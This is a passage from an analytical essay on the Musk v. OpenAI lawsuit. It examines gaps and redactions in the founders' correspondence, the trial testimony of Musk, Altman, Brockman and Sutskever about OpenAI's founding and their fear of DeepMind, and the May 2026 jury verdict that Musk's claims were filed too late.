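Some of the gaps in the record are redactions. In OpenAI's 2024 copy of Musk's letter of December 26, 2018, he writes that humanity's future is unfortunately in the hands of someone whose name OpenAI had removed. The trial exhibit shows the name, "Demis". OpenAI's 2024 copy of Brockman's January 2018 letter still hides which companies' advice the government was said to mistrust, and nobody has published the lines that follow his 2017 plan for a government project. Parties have ordinary reasons to remove names, such as avoiding a quarrel with someone outside the lawsuit, but in letters about rivals, these redactions tend to hide who the rivals were.

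The founders also moved many of their important discussions out of writing. Musk replied to the May 2015 email only that the idea was "probably worth a conversation", and there is no public transcript of that conversation. After sending the article about China in July 2017, he told Brockman that he had a "tentative game plan" and suggested talking at the weekend. OpenAI's lawyers said that critical conversations about the restructuring happened at that year's Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert. According to Roytburg, the judge let them ask Musk about his attendance but not about his alleged use of ketamine.

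In December 2018, Altman told Musk he was happy to discuss fundraising and "evolving hardware thoughts", but "would prefer not to put either of those in email". There is a strong innocent explanation, since he was negotiating with Microsoft and a leaked email could have hurt him. Still, money and computers were the two things the founders most often justified by pointing to Google.

Conversations about Hassabis also moved to the phone. In February 2018 Zilis texted Musk, pressing him to slow Hassabis down. Musk doubted he could, but said they could speak by phone that evening. In March 2019 Altman texted Musk that he had "some mild Demis updates to share", and they agreed to talk by phone. Musk and Altman expressed fear of DeepMind in their correspondence but gave very little evidence for it. If they had a detailed case, supported by facts about what Hassabis had done, they may have made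 it in calls like these.

Several messages have no known reply. In January 2016 someone, probably Hassabis, warned Musk that openness was dangerous and asked to hear his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders and approved Sutskever's comments, but the published correspondence contains no reply to the sender. According to the judge, Musk also did not respond when Altman sent him the investors' terms in August 2018 or the draft announcement of the capped-profit company in March 2019. He may have agreed, not read them, or telephoned.

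If the passages lawyers chose from a founder's notes don't mention a subject, that is weak evidence that the founder did not care about it. Suppose one in ten passages in the notes mentions DeepMind. If someone picked 12 passages at random, the chance that none would mention it is 0.9¹², or about 28 percent. But lawyers pick passages about money and promises. If only one in 50 of those mentions DeepMind, the chance rises to 0.98¹², or about 78 percent. A reader who treated the lawyers' selection as random would be too quick to conclude that the founder was not thinking about DeepMind.

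The largest gap in the record is correspondence that no comparable lawsuit has made public. The public knows Page and Hassabis mostly from the letters of people who wanted to beat them. Their own letters from 2013 to 2015 might show whether Google was as careless as Musk thought. The letters that Anthropic's founders wrote in 2020 and Safe Superintelligence's founders wrote in 2024 are also still private.

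### Musk on the stand

Musk testified for three days. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that he told the jurors the case was very simple, because "it's not OK to steal a charity". He also swore that OpenAI existed because Page had called him a specieist.

Musk's fear of Page is well supported by what he told his biographer before the founding. The insult has weaker support. Neither Musk nor Altman mentions Page or a quarrel in the main published letters of 2015, and the quarrel may have come after Altman proposed the laboratory. Musk's testimony therefore adds a cause that is missing from those letters. It benefited him by presenting him, rather than Altman, as the source of the idea and by giving his donations the humanitarian purpose that his legal claim required.

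Musk's testimony about control agrees with his September 2017 letter. He told the jury that he had first sought a majority stake and four of seven board seats, and that OpenAI's growth would have diluted both. In the letter, he wrote that he would have "initial control" but that this would "change quickly". *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers replied that he had given no assurance that he would ever give up his majority. The two accounts are compatible, because Musk could predict dilution without promising to give up his majority.

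Musk was less comfortable when OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked about emails from before the founding in which Musk had wondered whether an ordinary company would be better. He complained that the questions were "designed to trick me". He compared one to being asked whether he had stopped beating his wife, and the judge said they were not going to discuss that.

The jury formally tested only one recollection, Musk's account of when he realized what was happening. He described three phases: excitement, loss of confidence and, in late 2022, the thought that "these guys are betraying their promise". A text he sent Altman in October 2022, calling OpenAI's $20 billion valuation "a bait and switch", fits that date. But in September 2020 he had publicly called OpenAI "essentially captured by Microsoft". A late date would have saved his case, and the jury did not accept it. This is a reason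 to be cautious about his other recollections, including those about Page, which nobody had the same incentive to challenge.

Musk wanted any damages to go to OpenAI's charity rather than to himself, and he wanted Altman and Brockman removed. But he also owned a competitor, xAI, and he was angry. Two days before the trial, he texted Brockman about settling, and Brockman suggested that he drop his claims against the individual defendants. Musk replied that by the end of the week Brockman and Altman would be "the most hated men in America". The Next Web reported the exchange, which appears in a court filing. The jury never saw it because the judge ruled that settlement talks were inadmissible.

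### The claim that Altman used Musk's fear

In the federal complaint of August 2024, Musk alleged that Altman and Brockman had "intentionally courted and deceived" him. He said they had preyed on his "humanitarian concern about the existential dangers posed by artificial intelligence", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Accuses Sam Altman of Mishandling OpenAI in New Suit* (2024). If Musk is right, the race argument motivated him in 2015, and Altman used it to win his support.

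The emails support part of this claim. Altman wrote to Musk, a rich man who had spoken publicly about his fear of AI, and mentioned Google, the company Musk feared. Altman's colleagues also questioned his motives years before the lawsuit. In September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman told him that his stated reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed.

Other facts fit less well with the claim that Altman exploited Musk's fear of extinction. Altman's first email barely mentions extinction, which someone exploiting that fear would be expected to dwell on, and he had already published his warnings three months earlier. Musk also needed little persuading, since he had already tried to buy DeepMind. In the main published letters, Musk complains about control, pace, money and hypocrisy, but never says that Altman exaggerated the danger. That complaint probably came late, so it looks rather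 like an after-the-fact justification of Musk's own, though people who have been deceived also tend to find out late.

OpenAI defended itself without proving that Altman had been afraid, using arguments that could be true whether or not his fear was real. In 2024 its lawyers called the founding agreement Musk relied on "a fiction", according to Fortune. Its October 2025 motion argued that nobody had made a false statement that Musk could sue over, and that he had not been justified in relying on what he was told. At the trial Sarah Eddy, another of its lawyers, said that his money had come with no strings attached. After the verdict, Savitt called the suit a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", as WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported. A private note from early 2015 in which Altman worried about Google would have helped his reputation,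 but OpenAI did not need one to win, so the lack of such a note means little.

### Altman, Brockman and Sutskever

Altman testified that part of the reason for starting OpenAI was a belief that no single person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are", OPB reported. He likewise warned in a December 2015 draft against AI "concentrated in the hands of the few". But his main letters from that year do not make the point about good intentions. In May 2015 he asked only that someone other than Google be first, and in June he wanted five people, himself included, to decide how to use the technology for the good of the world. The idea that even a well-meaning person should not have sole control is much closer to what Sutskever and Brockman wrote in September 2017, when they were refusing Musk.

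Altman may have believed it all along, but in 2026 it was also the most useful thing he could say. It explained why OpenAI had refused Musk, and the jury could accept it without thinking badly of Musk. At the time, Altman was defending his job and OpenAI was preparing to go public.

He also testified that Musk first demanded 90 percent of the for-profit company and later came down, but still insisted on a majority (Taha, 2026, *Jury throws out Musk case against OpenAI*). A September 2017 message from Brockman confirms the demand for a majority, putting it at between 50 and 60 percent. The 90 percent figure is not in the published letters and may come from a conversation.

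Altman said he felt that Musk had abandoned OpenAI, had not kept his promises, and "didn't really care about the things I thought he cared about". The record supports the complaint about promises, since Musk gave only a small part of what he had offered in 2015. It is harder to believe that Musk did not care, because months after leaving the board he was still writing to people outside OpenAI about the need to keep Google honest.

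Brockman's testimony matches his papers more closely, perhaps because Musk's lawyers could confront him with his diary. Elizabeth Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge, quotes him saying that "Elon's engagement depended directly on how likely he thought it was we'd succeed." Musk had written almost the same thing in January 2018, when he threatened to reduce his involvement to "near zero" unless OpenAI improved. This fits poorly with the view that Musk acted only from fear, because a frightened donor might help more when Google pulls ahead. But he may have thought that OpenAI was past saving and that Tesla had a better chance.

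Brockman also said that he and Sutskever had considered removing Musk from the board, which, in Lopatto's summary, "felt right for the mission but wrong personally". According to the diary, they did decide against it on moral grounds, but the moral objection was Sutskever's. Brockman had a large stake in OpenAI, and so had as much reason as anyone to present himself well.

Brockman's diary fits less well with OpenAI's defense that it had to restructure to compete with DeepMind. In November 2017, he remarked that more money would not speed up the work "right now", which suggests that the founders were planning for later years and that the pressure from DeepMind was less immediate than a jury might have supposed.

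Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath in October 2025, two years after he helped fire Altman. In the best-known part of the deposition, which concerns the firing, he confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo for OpenAI's independent directors accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. This testimony is relevant to how far to trust Altman's account of the founding, but it is not evidence of why either man wanted to build AGI in 2015. By the time he testified, Sutskever had a reason to think badly of OpenAI, because he ran a competing laboratory, but also a reason not to harm it, because he still had a financial interest in it. His distrust was already plain in the letter of September 2017. His emails about openness and computers remain better evidence of his views on Google than anything he said eight years later.

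### The verdict

On May 18, 2026, the jury reached a verdict after deliberating for less than two hours. All nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted it immediately and said that a "substantial amount of evidence" supported it. She dismissed the claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, along with the claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI's leaders (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

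The verdict form covered only the time limit, so the jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed a charity or why its founders had wanted to build AGI. The fraud claims, which came closest to Musk's story of manipulation, had survived the January order, but Goldman does not list them among the claims dismissed in May.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced on May 19 that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December. The judge had suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because the date by which Musk knew enough to sue is a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn a jury's findings on such questions. If Musk wins a new trial, the lawyers will argue about the nonprofit again, and both sides could still agree that the founders feared Google without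 having to prove it.
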